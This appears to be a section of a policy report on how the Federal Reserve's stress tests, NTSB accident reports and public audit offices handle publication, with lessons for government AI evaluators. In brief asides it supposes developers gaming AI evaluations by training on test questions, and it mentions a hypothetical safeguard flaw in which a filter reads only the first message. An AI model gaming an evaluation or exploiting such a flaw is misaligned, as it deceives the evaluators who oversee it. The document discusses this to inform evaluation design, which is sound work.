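None of the government bodies that test AI models has a legal duty to publish what it finds. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, supervises the country's large banking groups and has had such a duty since 2010. It tests how private banks would cope with a severe recession and must publish a summary of the results. A bank that expects to do badly can't refuse the test or stop the release. But over the years, banks have gained considerable influence over how the Fed designs the test.

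### How a stress test works

A bank's capital is roughly the money its owners would lose before its depositors and lenders lost anything. Regulators usually measure it with the common equity tier 1 (CET1) ratio, which divides shareholders' equity by the bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more. The legal minimum is 4.5%.

For the test, the Fed writes a hypothetical recession, collects detailed data on each bank's loans and trading positions, and uses its own models to project the bank's income, losses and lowest capital ratio over nine quarters. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rose to 10%, house prices fell by 30% and share prices by 58%. The Federal Reserve (2026) projected that 32 banks would together lose nearly $708 billion and that their combined CET1 ratio would fall from 12.8% to 11.2%. It published each bank's results by name, so investors could see which banks came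 closest to the minimum.

### The duty, and the secrecy of ordinary bank examinations

Congress created the duty in the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the 2008 financial crisis. Under 12 U.S.C. 5365(i)(1), the Fed "shall publish a summary of the results" of its annual tests of the largest banks. The provision doesn't require the bank's consent and has no exception for results that would embarrass a bank or the government, so the Fed would break the law if it withheld the summary at an official's request.

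The Fed's own rules add a deadline. As of June 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Review of the Board's analysis; publication of summary results* (2014) required the Fed to publish by 30 June and to tell banks the expected date at least 14 days ahead. The notice gives banks time to prepare a reply to investors, but no power to change the results. Dodd-Frank also requires large banks to run their own stress tests and publish a summary, which gives the public a second estimate.

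If the Fed did not publish the results, an outsider could try to sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts compel action that an agency has unlawfully withheld. The outsider would first have to show a personal injury. In 1998 the Supreme Court accepted that voters were injured when they could not get information that election law required to be public, and an investor could make a similar argument about stress test results.

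The statute doesn't define "summary" or mention results for individual banks. The Fed's own rule requires it to report on each bank, and the Fed can amend that rule. In 2018 Congress limited the annual tests to banks with at least $250 billion in assets and told the Fed to test those with $100 billion to $250 billion periodically. The provision for these smaller banks doesn't itself require the Fed to publish their results, though the Fed does.

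The Fed's rules make the findings of its ordinary bank examinations confidential, unlike its stress test results. In these examinations, examiners visit banks, list their weaknesses and grade them from 1 to 5. A bank may not announce its own grade without permission. The Freedom of Information Act has a separate exemption for examination reports, so a journalist can't get them with the argument that won the release of the Veterans Administration's hearing-aid scores.

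When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had not yet undergone its first Fed stress test. Its examiners had 31 open findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. The public learned this a month later from a Fed review. Supervisors could argue that publishing the findings earlier would only have started the run on the bank sooner, and that banks are more candid when examiners keep what they learn confidential.

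### The 2009 test and the banks' objections

The Fed published bank-by-bank stress test results once, in 2009, before it had any duty to do so. In late February of that year, when investors doubted whether large banks could survive, the Fed and two other regulators began testing the 19 largest American banking groups. In *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, a speech he gave as the Fed's chairman, Bernanke (2009) called the exercise unprecedented. On 7 May the regulators announced that ten of the 19 banks had to raise a total of $74.6 billion. *Power Point* (Sellers, 2009) reported that Bank of America had the largest shortfall, at $33.9 billion.

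Two days later the Wall Street Journal reported that the Fed's initial figures had been much higher. *Banks Won Concessions on Stress Tests* (Enrich, Fitzpatrick and Eckblad, 2009) says the Fed cut them after two weeks of "intense bargaining". IBTimes' *Fed cut banks deficits after negotiations report* says Citigroup's shortfall fell from about $35 billion to $5.5 billion after its executives persuaded the Fed to count the benefits of pending transactions. At least half of the 19 banks had objected to their preliminary results. Newser's *Under pressure Fed cooked some stress test results* adds that banks argued the Fed had underestimated their future revenue and their ability to cut costs.

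*The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), the Federal Reserve's official report, contains figures that partly answer the accusation. A table gives each bank's capital gap at the end of 2008, then subtracts capital the bank had since raised or arranged and the effect of its early 2009 results.

| Bank | Earlier shortfall, according to the press | Gap before deductions, according to the Fed | Final shortfall |
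|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup | About $35 billion | $92.6 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Bank of America | More than $50 billion | $46.5 billion | $33.9 billion |
| Wells Fargo | $17.3 billion | $17.3 billion | $13.7 billion |
| Fifth Third | $2.6 billion | $2.6 billion | $1.1 billion |

The supposedly hidden figures for Wells Fargo and Fifth Third match those the Fed published. Citigroup's gap is even larger in the official table than in the press, mainly because the Fed's deductions included a planned exchange of preferred shares for common stock. Only Bank of America's reported figure is higher than anything the table shows for the bank, which suggests that the Fed lowered its estimate before it reached the figures it published. A spokesperson for the bank said that regulators had corrected their own mistakes and that this "wasn't lobbying".

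Readers could therefore see most of the reductions, but not which ones the banks had requested or how the Fed had first responded. Some were probably legitimate corrections. If a bank has sold a division since December, counting the proceeds makes the result more accurate, though counting a sale that might still fall through is more generous to the bank. Officials told the Journal that they had responded to the banks' feedback while keeping the tests rigorous.

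The Fed's choice of capital measure may have mattered as much as the bargaining. The Journal reported that the Fed used a different measure from the one analysts and investors had expected. *How Banks Cut Stress Test Cap Requirements in Half* (2009), a post on a financial commentator's blog, put the additional shortfall under the expected measure at $68 billion. That is almost as much as the published total, and comparing the draft with the final report would not have revealed it.

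The period for objections also caused leaks. On 28 April, an Associated Press story in the Washington Times (2009) reported that Citigroup and Bank of America had learned they might need more capital and planned to rebut the findings. Citigroup's shares fell 5.9% before the market opened. For more than a week, investors knew that regulators had bad news about the two banks but not how bad it was.

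### What published results told investors

By November 2009 the ten banks had increased their common equity by more than $77 billion, according to a Fed statement circulated by the Dallas Fed (2009). In the same statement, the Fed credited the published results with raising public confidence, though it was judging its own work. The Treasury had promised to supply capital to any tested bank that could not raise it privately, which may have reassured investors more than the disclosure did.

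*The Information Value of the Stress Test* (2014), by Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino, is an event study of the 2009 release. It estimates how each bank's shares would have moved with the wider market, and treats the difference between that and the actual movement as the reaction to the news. Investors had largely worked out which banks would need more capital, but not how much. Banks with larger capital gaps than expected lost more of their market value. If the Fed had published only a list of the banks that needed capital, without the amounts, investors would have learned little.

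Mark Flannery, Beverly Hirtle and Anna Kovner studied later tests as well in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (2017). They pointed out that averaging share price movements can hide a reaction. If one bank's shares rise by 3% on the results and another's fall by 3%, the average is zero, although investors learned something about both. They therefore measured the size of each movement in either direction, along with the volume of trading. They found that both were unusually high around the releases, especially for riskier banks and those with more debt, and found no evidence that analysts did less research of their own because the Fed was publishing.

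These studies are good evidence that the results gave investors new information. They don't show that publication made the banks safer, because share prices can react to a result that nobody later acts on.

### When disclosure can do harm

Economists have also worked out conditions under which a regulator should withhold some results. In *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (2018), Itay Goldstein and Yaron Leitner model banks that need to sell assets to raise enough cash to survive. In the simplest version, the regulator knows what each bank's assets are worth, but the banks and the buyers don't.

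Suppose three banks hold assets worth $80 million, $100 million and $130 million, and each needs $100 million. If the regulator publishes nothing, buyers offer every bank the average, about $103 million, and all three survive. If it publishes everything, the weakest bank gets only $80 million and fails, because disclosure removes the insurance that the banks were unknowingly giving each other.

The conclusion changes if the weakest bank's assets are worth $60 million. The average is then below $97 million, so all three banks fail if the regulator says nothing. If the regulator identifies the weakest bank, buyers will pay the other two an average of $115 million, and both survive. The best policy therefore depends on how bad the situation is, and sometimes the regulator should reveal only part of what it knows.

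*Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* (2014), by Goldstein and Haresh Sapra, surveys the wider costs of disclosure. Depositors may overreact to public news because each expects the others to react. Banks may choose investments that look good in the test over ones that are better in the long term. Traders may also gather less information, leaving supervisors with less to learn from market prices. Flannery and colleagues looked for a similar effect among analysts and didn't find it. Despite these costs, Goldstein and Sapra concluded that disclosure was beneficial overall because it promotes financial stability.

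In June 2020 the Fed published bank-by-bank stress test results for a scenario it had written before the pandemic, but only aggregate results for three hypothetical pandemic recessions. In those scenarios, the banks' combined capital ratio fell from 12.0% to between 7.7% and 9.5%. The Fed said several banks would approach the minimum in the two harsher recessions, but it didn't name them. That December it published bank-by-bank results from a second round of tests against new pandemic scenarios.

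The Fed had a legal basis for withholding the names in June. Dodd-Frank lets it use "other analytic techniques" besides the required tests, and the duty to publish doesn't cover those techniques. Naming the weakest banks during a panic could have started a run. But investors had to guess which banks the warning was about, much as readers of the UK AI institute's pooled figures must guess which chatbot has the weakest safeguards.

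The argument that publishing bad results could cause a run applies less well to AI developers. A harsh report may reduce a developer's sales, but its customers have no deposits to withdraw. AI evaluators have a different reason for caution, because a published weakness could help attackers. Congress required the Federal Reserve to publish stress test results even though bad news can itself cause a bank to fail.

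### From contesting the results to contesting the test

Since 2020, a bank's test result has also set part of its capital requirement, called the stress capital buffer. According to the Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026), the Fed adds the largest projected fall in the bank's capital ratio to four quarters of dividends, and the buffer is that sum or 2.5%, whichever is higher. For example, if a bank's ratio falls from 12% to 9% in the test and its dividends equal 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets, the buffer is 3.5%. With the 4.5% minimum, the bank needs a ratio of at least 8%, before any surcharge for the very largest banks. If its risk-weighted assets total $1 trillion, each additional percentage point requires another $10 billion of capital.

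A bank that disagrees with its buffer has 15 days to ask the Fed to reconsider. The Fed rejected all five requests in 2020, but it cut Goldman Sachs's buffer from 6.4% to 6.2% in 2024 and Morgan Stanley's from 5.1% to 4.3% in 2025. The banks appealed after the Fed had published the test results, and the results stayed public even when the Fed lowered a buffer. An AI developer could similarly be allowed to contest a restriction on its model while the evaluator's score stayed public.

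The banks' trade associations objected more broadly that the Fed was setting capital requirements with models and scenarios on which the public had never been able to comment. On 23 December 2024 the Fed announced in *Due to evolving legal landscape & changes in the framework* (2024) that it would seek comment on major changes to the stress tests, citing recent shifts in administrative law. The associations sued the next day anyway. SIFMA's *Fed Proposal Marks Progress in Improving Stress Test Transparency* lists the plaintiffs as the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and two Ohio business groups.

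The plaintiffs argued that the models and scenarios worked as binding rules, which the Administrative Procedure Act generally requires an agency to publish in draft. They did not ask the court to make the results secret. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, later said she was disappointed that the Fed had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

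In April 2025 the Fed proposed averaging each bank's results over two years. In October it published its models and proposed to invite comment every year on the scenarios and on any material change to the models (*Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Federal Reserve Capital Stress Testing*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025). In February 2026 it froze the existing capital buffers until 2027 so that new ones could reflect public comments. The 2026 test results were therefore published but had no effect on any bank's buffer. Barr dissented because the freeze left requirements at "outdated levels" (*Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, 2026).

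The Fed adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). They closely follow the proposals, and averaging begins in 2028. The Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level, according to a Chinese news report (Bao (鲍), *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). The duty to publish a summary of the results stayed in place throughout.

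### The arguments over opening up the models

Bowman defends the changes as a matter of fairness. If a government model determines how many billions of dollars a company must hold, she argues, the company should be able to see the model and point out its errors. Reg Report's *Fed opens stress tests to public comment* (2025) quotes her as saying that capital requirements should not be "shielded from meaningful public scrutiny". Christopher Waller, another governor, argued in a statement from the Federal Reserve (2025) that openness would build confidence in the test and that public comments would improve it. Openness also lets outside researchers check whether the Fed has been too lenient as well as too strict.

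Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor as vice chair for supervision, cast the only dissenting vote. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) predicted that comments would push toward lower capital requirements, because banks have a strong reason to complain about a model that overstates their losses and none to report one that understates them. He calculated that the proposed models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in the 2024 and 2025 tests, equivalent to roughly $115 billion of capital.

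According to the proposal, a new model of bank revenue would largely offset this. Barr doubted the offset would last, because the model relied on the industry's own estimates and so rewarded banks for optimism. In September 2026, Bao reports, the Fed asked for more comments on how to model part of that revenue. This leaves some doubt about the promise that overall requirements will not change.

Averaging also has a drawback. If a bank's projected fall in capital rises from 2 percentage points one year to 4 the next, the Fed will base the buffer on the average, 3. The Levy Economics Institute points out that this is harmless when results fluctuate randomly, but slows the buffer's response when risk is rising steadily.

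### Preparing for a published test

Banks can also use a published model to prepare for the test. If the Fed's model assumes losses of 5% on a type of loan on which a bank privately expects to lose 8%, the bank can make more of these loans and look safer in the test than it is. Barr also warned of temporary hedges that a bank could not maintain in a real crisis, and of banks crowding into assets for which the models project low losses. Governor Lisa Cook raised a similar concern about announcing scenarios early, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*.

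Banks may have done some of this even when they knew less about the models. Marcia Millon Cornett and colleagues, in *An Examination of Bank Behavior around Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (2020), found that tested banks raised their capital ratios more than other banks did in the quarter whose figures the Fed used, and that the pattern then reversed. Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala, in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (2016), found that for banks that took both the 2013 and 2014 tests, projected losses in the two years were almost perfectly correlated. Some similarity is natural because a bank's business changes slowly, but a test with predictable results gives investors little new information.

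The worst precedent is the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored mortgage companies. Their regulator wrote the test into a detailed public rule and left the model unchanged for years. Both companies looked adequately capitalised until shortly before the government rescued them in 2008. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), by Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen, traced much of the error to the outdated model and to a house price scenario that was too mild. This supports Barr's fear that a test that is hard to change will become outdated, though the Fed's new rules allow yearly updates.

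In a 2019 rule, the Federal Reserve acknowledged that more detail would make the test more credible, but also noted the warning that banks could reverse-engineer it. For several years it compromised by describing its models more fully and publishing the loss rates they produced for sample loans, while keeping the complete models secret. According to Orrick (2025), Barr's alternative was to stop using the results to set capital requirements directly. Banks would then have less to gain from manipulating the test, and the Fed could change it quickly.

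Government AI evaluations are closer to Barr's alternative, since a score doesn't automatically impose any requirement on the developer. If a law made a model's launch depend on its score, developers would have much more reason to fight over the test's design, and probably a stronger legal claim to see it in advance. Advance disclosure would also do more damage than it does in banking, because a developer could train on the test questions, whereas a bank has to rearrange billions of dollars of assets to suit a known stress test model. An AI evaluator could take comments on its types of task and grading method while keeping the specific tasks secret until it retires them.

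## Accident reports of the US National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American transport accidents. Unlike the Federal Reserve, which can run its stress tests with its own staff and models, the NTSB often needs help from engineers at the company that built the aircraft or car to explain a crash. It lets those engineers join the investigation, but the company doesn't write or approve the report. An AI evaluator that needs a developer's help to understand a model has much the same problem.

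The Board began in 1967 as part of the new Department of Transportation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* (2007). Congress made it independent with a 1974 act so that it could criticise the department and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft and runs air traffic control. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. The Board can only report its findings and recommend changes. It can't ground an aircraft or order a recall, so most of its influence comes from publication.

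### How a company takes part

After an accident, the NTSB's lead investigator invites organisations that can provide technical help to become "parties" to the investigation. In a plane crash these might be the airline, the makers of the aircraft and engines, and the pilots' union. The FAA takes part in aviation cases automatically, but a company has no right to party status. Party staff join working groups on subjects such as engines or flight recorders, each led by an NTSB investigator. They help examine the wreckage and check the group's factual notes for mistakes. The Board doesn't accept lawyers or insurers as party representatives.

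Each party signs an agreement to follow the NTSB's direction and states that it is taking part to give technical help, not to prepare for a lawsuit. Until the Board makes information public, a party may not release it without the Board's approval. A party may use the information internally to fix a hazard, so if a manufacturer learns in the first week that a valve can jam, it can start redesigning the valve at once.

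The party agreement requires the company to get the investigator's permission to publish, which is the reverse of a consent clause. The Board itself can brief reporters during the investigation and usually issues a short preliminary report within about a month.

Before issuing its final report, the Board opens a public docket, an online file of factual reports, interviews and test data. Parties to the investigation may submit their own proposed findings and their own account of the cause, which the Board adds to the docket. NTSB staff then write the analysis without the parties. Unlike the bodies that public auditors examine, the parties don't get to comment on the draft report. The Board's members discuss the draft and vote on it, normally in a public meeting, and any member who disagrees can add a statement. A party that thinks the Board got it wrong can petition for reconsideration.

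The Board can use a company's expertise and still reject its account of an accident, as it did after a Boeing 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing all 132 people aboard. A Boeing engineer studying test data noticed that a jam in a hydraulic valve could make the rudder move the wrong way. Boeing nevertheless argued in its submission that the evidence did not prove a rudder malfunction, and suggested that the pilots might have caused the rudder's movement. In 1999 the Board concluded that a jammed valve had most likely reversed the rudder.

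### The duty to publish, and its gaps

These procedures come largely from the Board's own regulations, which it can rewrite. The Board began reviewing its investigation rules in 2012 and proposed reorganising them in 2014, according to ARSA, a trade association for aircraft repair businesses. The duty to publish is more secure because Congress wrote it into the U.S. Code. Under 49 U.S.C. 1131(e), the Board must report on the facts and circumstances of each accident it investigates and "shall make each report available to the public". Since 2024 it has had to do so online and free of charge.

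The same section bars other federal agencies from taking part in the Board's decision on probable cause, although they may help with the investigation. The FAA can supply an expert on air traffic control, for example, but can't vote against a finding that its controllers made a mistake. A similar rule for AI would let the NSA help an evaluator test a model's hacking skills, but not decide what the test had found.

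The statute sets no deadline for a report. Since 2024, if a report isn't finished within two years of the accident, the Board has had to explain the delay to one committee in each house of Congress and update them every 90 days. This makes delays harder to hide but doesn't prevent them. A two-year wait is tolerable for an aircraft that may fly for another 25 years, but too long for an AI model that may be out of use by then.

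The duty to publish also applies only to accidents the Board investigates. It must investigate every civil aircraft accident, but it can choose which road accidents to investigate. If Congress required an AI evaluator to publish its findings but let it choose its tests freely, the evaluator could avoid an awkward report by not testing the model.

### Releasing trade secrets for safety

49 U.S.C. 1114(b) authorizes the Board to disclose business information that the Trade Secrets Act otherwise protects. The current text, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Disclosure, Availability, and Use of Information*, allows disclosure "to the public to protect health and safety". The Board must first notify the company and let it comment, in writing or in a closed session, much as American consumer product law gives manufacturers notice of a warning. The company can object but cannot block the disclosure. The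 Board can skip notice and comment if the delay would be dangerous.

Until May 2024 the provision covered only trade secrets. Congress then extended it to all confidential information that the Trade Secrets Act protects. This clarified the Board's power to release other business information to the public for safety reasons, but it also meant that the Board may otherwise share that information only with other agencies, congressional committees and courts.

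Another clause requires the Board to disclose the information "only in a way designed to preserve its confidentiality", which is hard to reconcile with telling the public. The most sensible reading is that the Board should reveal no more than safety requires. Suppose an AI evaluator had the same power and found that a model's safeguard failed because a filter read only the user's first message. The evaluator could hear the developer's objections, then warn customers about the weakness without revealing the filter's code.

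The Board may not release audio from cockpit recordings, but it must publish any parts of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident. This lets the public see the evidence behind a finding while preserving some of the pilots' privacy.

One part of section 1114 would be risky for an AI law to copy. The Board may not disclose safety information that someone gave it voluntarily, outside an accident investigation, if it finds that disclosure would discourage others from providing such information. This works for the Board because it has other powers to get evidence for its investigations. An AI evaluator that depends on voluntary access gets nearly all its information voluntarily, so the same exception could exempt most of its findings from a duty to publish.

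### The bar on using reports in damages suits

Under 49 U.S.C. 1154(b), no part of a Board report on an accident "may be admitted into evidence or used in a civil action for damages" arising from a matter in the report. Without this rule, a plaintiff could read the Board's conclusions to a jury, so a company's lawyers might tell its engineers to say as little as possible to investigators. The rule also gives companies less reason to fight over the report's wording.

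Companies have invoked the bar on using Board reports at trial. In 1989 a United Airlines DC-10 crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, after an engine disk broke apart. The Board traced the break to a crack that United's inspections had missed in a disk made by General Electric. Survivors and victims' families wanted to use the report at trial, including in their claims for punitive damages. The Northern District of Illinois' *In Re Air Crash Disaster at Sioux City, Iowa* (1991) records that both companies asked the court to exclude any reference to it. The bar can also exclude expert evidence that relies on a report. In a later helicopter case, a court in Washington State struck out a Board report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*.

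But the protection is narrower than the statute's wording suggests. The Board's regulations in the eCFR distinguish its own accident report, which contains the probable cause, from the investigators' factual reports, which plaintiffs can generally use in court. An engineer who admits that a test failed can therefore expect to see the admission in court if it appears in a factual report.

The bar on using reports in court also forces victims to pay their own experts to prove what the government may already have worked out. A similar bar might not be worthwhile for AI evaluations. Crash investigators depend heavily on what employees tell them, but AI evaluators can learn a lot by running the model themselves, so they would benefit less from the candour a bar encourages. The argument for a bar is stronger for embedded assessments, which rely on interviews and internal records.

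### Talking to Congress without clearance

Federal agencies normally submit their budget requests and congressional testimony to the White House budget office for approval before sending them to Congress. Under section 1113(c) of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, when the Board sends the president or the budget office a budget request, congressional testimony, a recommendation for a new law or comments on a bill, it must send Congress a copy at the same time. No other agency or official may require the Board to submit these documents for approval or comment before Congress gets them.

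The Board communicates directly with Congress. Its chairwoman addressed the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) to the leaders of both houses. In March 2023 the Board sent Congress a draft bill, and several provisions of the 2024 law that amended the Board's powers came from that draft, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2024).

The duty in section 1131 protects accident reports. Section 1113(c) doesn't cover them, but it lets the Board warn Congress about interference or a lack of money. CAISI has no equivalent of section 1113(c), so after its reports were halted, members of Congress had to raise the matter with the administration.

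### Tesla's loss of party status

On 23 March 2018 a Tesla Model X using the Autopilot driver-assistance system hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing the driver, Walter Huang. Tesla became a party to the investigation. Within a week it published two blog posts about the crash, disclosing that Autopilot was on, that the car had not detected Huang's hands on the wheel in the last six seconds, and that he had received warnings earlier in the drive. In April it said that the crash could only have happened because Huang was not paying attention.

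The Board revoked Tesla's party status on 12 April, saying that releases of incomplete information did not help safety or the public. Tesla replied that it had already withdrawn, and complained that the Board wanted it to stay silent for a year or more while others made misleading claims about Autopilot.

Tesla's complaint about the long silence was reasonable, but the preliminary report in June showed why the Board objected to piecemeal disclosure. The car had steered left into the area in front of the barrier and then sped up from 62 to almost 71 miles per hour in the last three seconds before the crash. Tesla's statements about Huang's hands were accurate but omitted these facts.

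The Board completed its investigation and report without Tesla as a party. In February 2020 it found that Autopilot had steered the car off course because of the system's limitations, and that Huang had not responded, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone. It also blamed Tesla's ineffective monitoring of drivers' attention.

### The sanction on Boeing

In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. A month later the Board's preliminary report indicated that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place had been missing when the aircraft left the factory. At a factory briefing on 25 June, a Boeing executive told reporters how the company thought this had happened, saying that an employee had failed to fill out a required document.

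Two days later the Board accused Boeing of "blatantly" violating its rules and the party agreement by releasing unpublished investigative information and speculating about the cause. It also objected that Boeing had described the investigation as a search for the person responsible for the work. Boeing apologised and said it had meant to make clear that it was responsible for the accident.

Boeing kept its party status but lost access to information the Board produced during the investigation. The Board also barred the company from questioning other participants at a hearing that August, said it would subpoena the records it needed, and reported the matter to the Justice Department's fraud section. This response was milder than expelling Boeing, perhaps because the Board still needed help from the only people who knew how the factory worked.

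The hearing went ahead, and the Board voted on its findings in June 2025. It blamed Boeing for failing to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight, and found that the FAA had supervised Boeing ineffectively. The Board treated a paperwork error in the case as a failure of the company's system rather than of one employee.

The Board could punish both companies because it did not depend on their goodwill for evidence. It can issue subpoenas and ask a federal court to enforce them. Companies benefit from party status because they learn early what investigators are finding and can put forward their own explanation. If UK AISI or CAISI expelled a developer for leaking, the institute might also lose access to the model it was testing. Expulsion has a drawback even for the NTSB, because a manufacturer that no longer sees the evidence may take longer to find and fix a hazard.

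### The conflict of interest in the party system

The companies that help the Board investigate accidents are often the ones that victims sue. In 2000 Cynthia Lebow and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, warned that this conflict of interest could undermine an investigation's integrity, or at least appear to. The Board had commissioned their study, *Safety in the Skies*.

A party can influence the result without falsifying anything. Its engineers know which tests might expose a weakness and which old documents mention it, and they can be less helpful about those than about others. The bar on using reports in court doesn't remove the incentive to do this, and may redirect it toward the factual reports, which plaintiffs can use. A company facing a lawsuit therefore has most to gain from shaping the facts, and it can try to do so in the working groups, which don't include victims'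 families.

RAND wanted the Board to rely more on outside experts from universities and government laboratories, who have no stake in the lawsuits, but it didn't recommend abolishing the party system. The Board defends the system on practical grounds. It has only about 400 staff and can't employ a specialist on every aircraft, ship and train. Its own investigators run the working groups, and it keeps the parties out of the analysis. The parties also have opposing interests, so an airline has good reason to speak up if the manufacturer's account leaves out a design fault.

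That last argument is persuasive for a plane crash, where the manufacturer, the airline and the union may each want to blame another. It is weaker when one company holds most of the technical knowledge. In an earlier Autopilot investigation, the Board had to rely on Tesla to decode the car's data. Evaluations of AI models usually involve a single developer, and no rival expert taking part knows the model as well. RAND's remedy would therefore matter more for AI evaluators than for the NTSB.

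### Removing a Board member

By statute, a president may remove a member of the Board only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In early May 2025 President Trump removed Alvin Brown, the vice chair, whose term was due to run until the end of 2026. The administration gave no reason, according to a letter to the president from the Office of Senator Warner (2025), and the Board had nearly 1,250 domestic investigations open at the time.

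Brown sued in June. Democracy Forward's *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), which Brown's lawyers filed that December, calls the removal illegal. It also alleges that the removal was part of a pattern of dismissing Black leaders (Fortune, 2025). The government asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the protection from removal was unconstitutional.

In March 2026 the White House fired a second member, Todd Inman, whose term had more than a year and a half left. *White House says NTSB member Todd Inman fired over alleged misconduct* (Funk, 2026) reported that officials accused him of drinking on the job and harassing staff, which he denied. Two weeks before the firing, the Senate had confirmed John DeLeeuw, an American Airlines executive, to Brown's old seat, according to Flying's *NTSB Member Says He Was Fired by White House*.

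Neither removal has a documented link to an accident report. The Board criticised the FAA over the door plug seven weeks after Brown's removal, so the first firing didn't stop it from blaming another government agency. But members who know they can be fired may be more careful in future findings, and outsiders would have no way to tell.

### What the Supreme Court left open

On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent that had protected them, which put similar protections at dozens of other agencies in doubt. The same day, the Court upheld the protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the central bank's distinct history. The Federal Reserve, which publishes bank stress tests, therefore keeps a safeguard that a new AI evaluator could hardly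 claim.

The Court didn't rule on the NTSB. It left open whether Congress can protect officials from removal if they exercise no executive power, and pointed to a passage in *Buckley v. Valeo*, a 1976 election-law case. That passage distinguishes investigating and informing, which Congress could assign to its own committees, from enforcing the law in court. The best argument for protecting the NTSB's members is that it mostly investigates and informs. But it also issues regulations, sues to enforce its subpoenas and hears pilots' appeals against the loss of their licences. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists issuing regulations for private parties, deciding cases and suing in federal court among the powers the Court considers executive. A court would therefore probably let the president remove the Board's members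 at will.

A US government body that only tests AI models and publishes the results has the best chance of keeping its leaders protected from removal, but it would depend on developers to grant access voluntarily. If Congress also lets it demand models and sue developers that refuse, the president can probably fire its leaders.

The Board would still have to publish its reports if its members lost their protection from removal. A president could then replace them but couldn't lawfully order the new members to withhold a report. The duty to publish puts few limits on what a report concludes, though, so new members could choose softer wording and still comply. A president could also leave seats empty. The Board needs three members for a quorum, so with only two it could not vote on a report. The 2024 rule on late reports would then require the Board to keep telling Congress why the report was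 not finished.

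## Public audit offices, and an Australian report cut at a company's request

Public audit offices check how governments spend money. In Britain, the United States and Australia, the head of the office largely decides what a report says and when it comes out, and is much harder to remove than a member of the NTSB. These offices let the bodies they examine dispute a draft. If AI evaluators did the same, a developer would try at that stage to get "7 of 10 tasks" changed to "some tasks". The arrangement usually works, but in 2018 an Australian minister cut passages from an audit report after a defence company complained about it.

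### Who decides what an auditor may publish

INTOSAI, the worldwide association of national audit offices, set the international standard in its 2007 Mexico Declaration. The declaration's eight principles include a right and an obligation to report. Auditors should be free to decide the content and timing of their reports, subject to any reporting rules in law, and to publish them after delivering them to the legislature or another authority named in law. They should consider the audited body's views where appropriate, but they don't need its consent. The declaration isn't a treaty, so an auditor resisting a minister has to rely on national law.

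In Britain that law is mainly the National Audit Act 1983. It gave the Comptroller and Auditor General, who runs the National Audit Office, complete discretion over which value-for-money examinations to carry out and how. That rule is now in a 2011 act. The Comptroller is an officer of the House of Commons, serves a single ten-year term and can be removed only if both Houses of Parliament request it. Departments must hand over the documents the Comptroller reasonably requires.

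Under the 1983 Act, the auditor "may" report the results to the Commons. The Veterans Administration had similar discretion and kept its hearing-aid scores secret, but the British auditor is outside the department being examined and has little to gain from withholding results.

Even so, permission to publish doesn't guarantee publication. In 1992 the National Audit Office finished a report on Al-Yamamah, a huge sale of British military aircraft to Saudi Arabia. The chairman of the Commons Public Accounts Committee, an opposition MP, decided that the report was too sensitive to publish, and it has stayed secret without a minister having to order it.

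The American equivalent, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), belongs to Congress. The president alone can't dismiss its head, the Comptroller General, who serves a 15-year term. Under 31 U.S.C. 717, GAO must evaluate a federal programme if either house orders it or the responsible committee asks, so it can't refuse such an evaluation to avoid an awkward finding.

Section 716 gives GAO access to agency records. An agency that refuses a written request has 20 days to explain why. GAO can then report the refusal to Congress and eventually sue. But GAO can't sue over certain intelligence records, and the president or the White House budget director can block a lawsuit over some other records by certifying that disclosure could substantially impair the government's operations. The American executive can therefore prevent some findings by withholding the evidence auditors would need to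 make them.

GAO also respects agencies' decisions to classify information. It can give Congress a full report and publish a shorter version stating that it has left out sensitive material. Under GAO's own policy, the member of Congress who requested a report can delay its public release by up to 30 days.

### How a draft becomes a report

Auditors usually discuss their early findings with officials, who may produce a document that leads the auditors to revise them. The audit office then sends a formal draft to the audited body and may send extracts to companies that the draft discusses. Unlike a party to an NTSB investigation, the audited body can read the draft conclusions and try to change them.

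In Australia the recipients have 28 days to comment, and the Auditor-General must consider their comments and print them in the final report. The American rule, 31 U.S.C. 718, normally allows agencies no more than 30 days. GAO can allow more time only if the agency shows that it is necessary and likely to make the report more accurate. An agency can't delay the report by missing the deadline.

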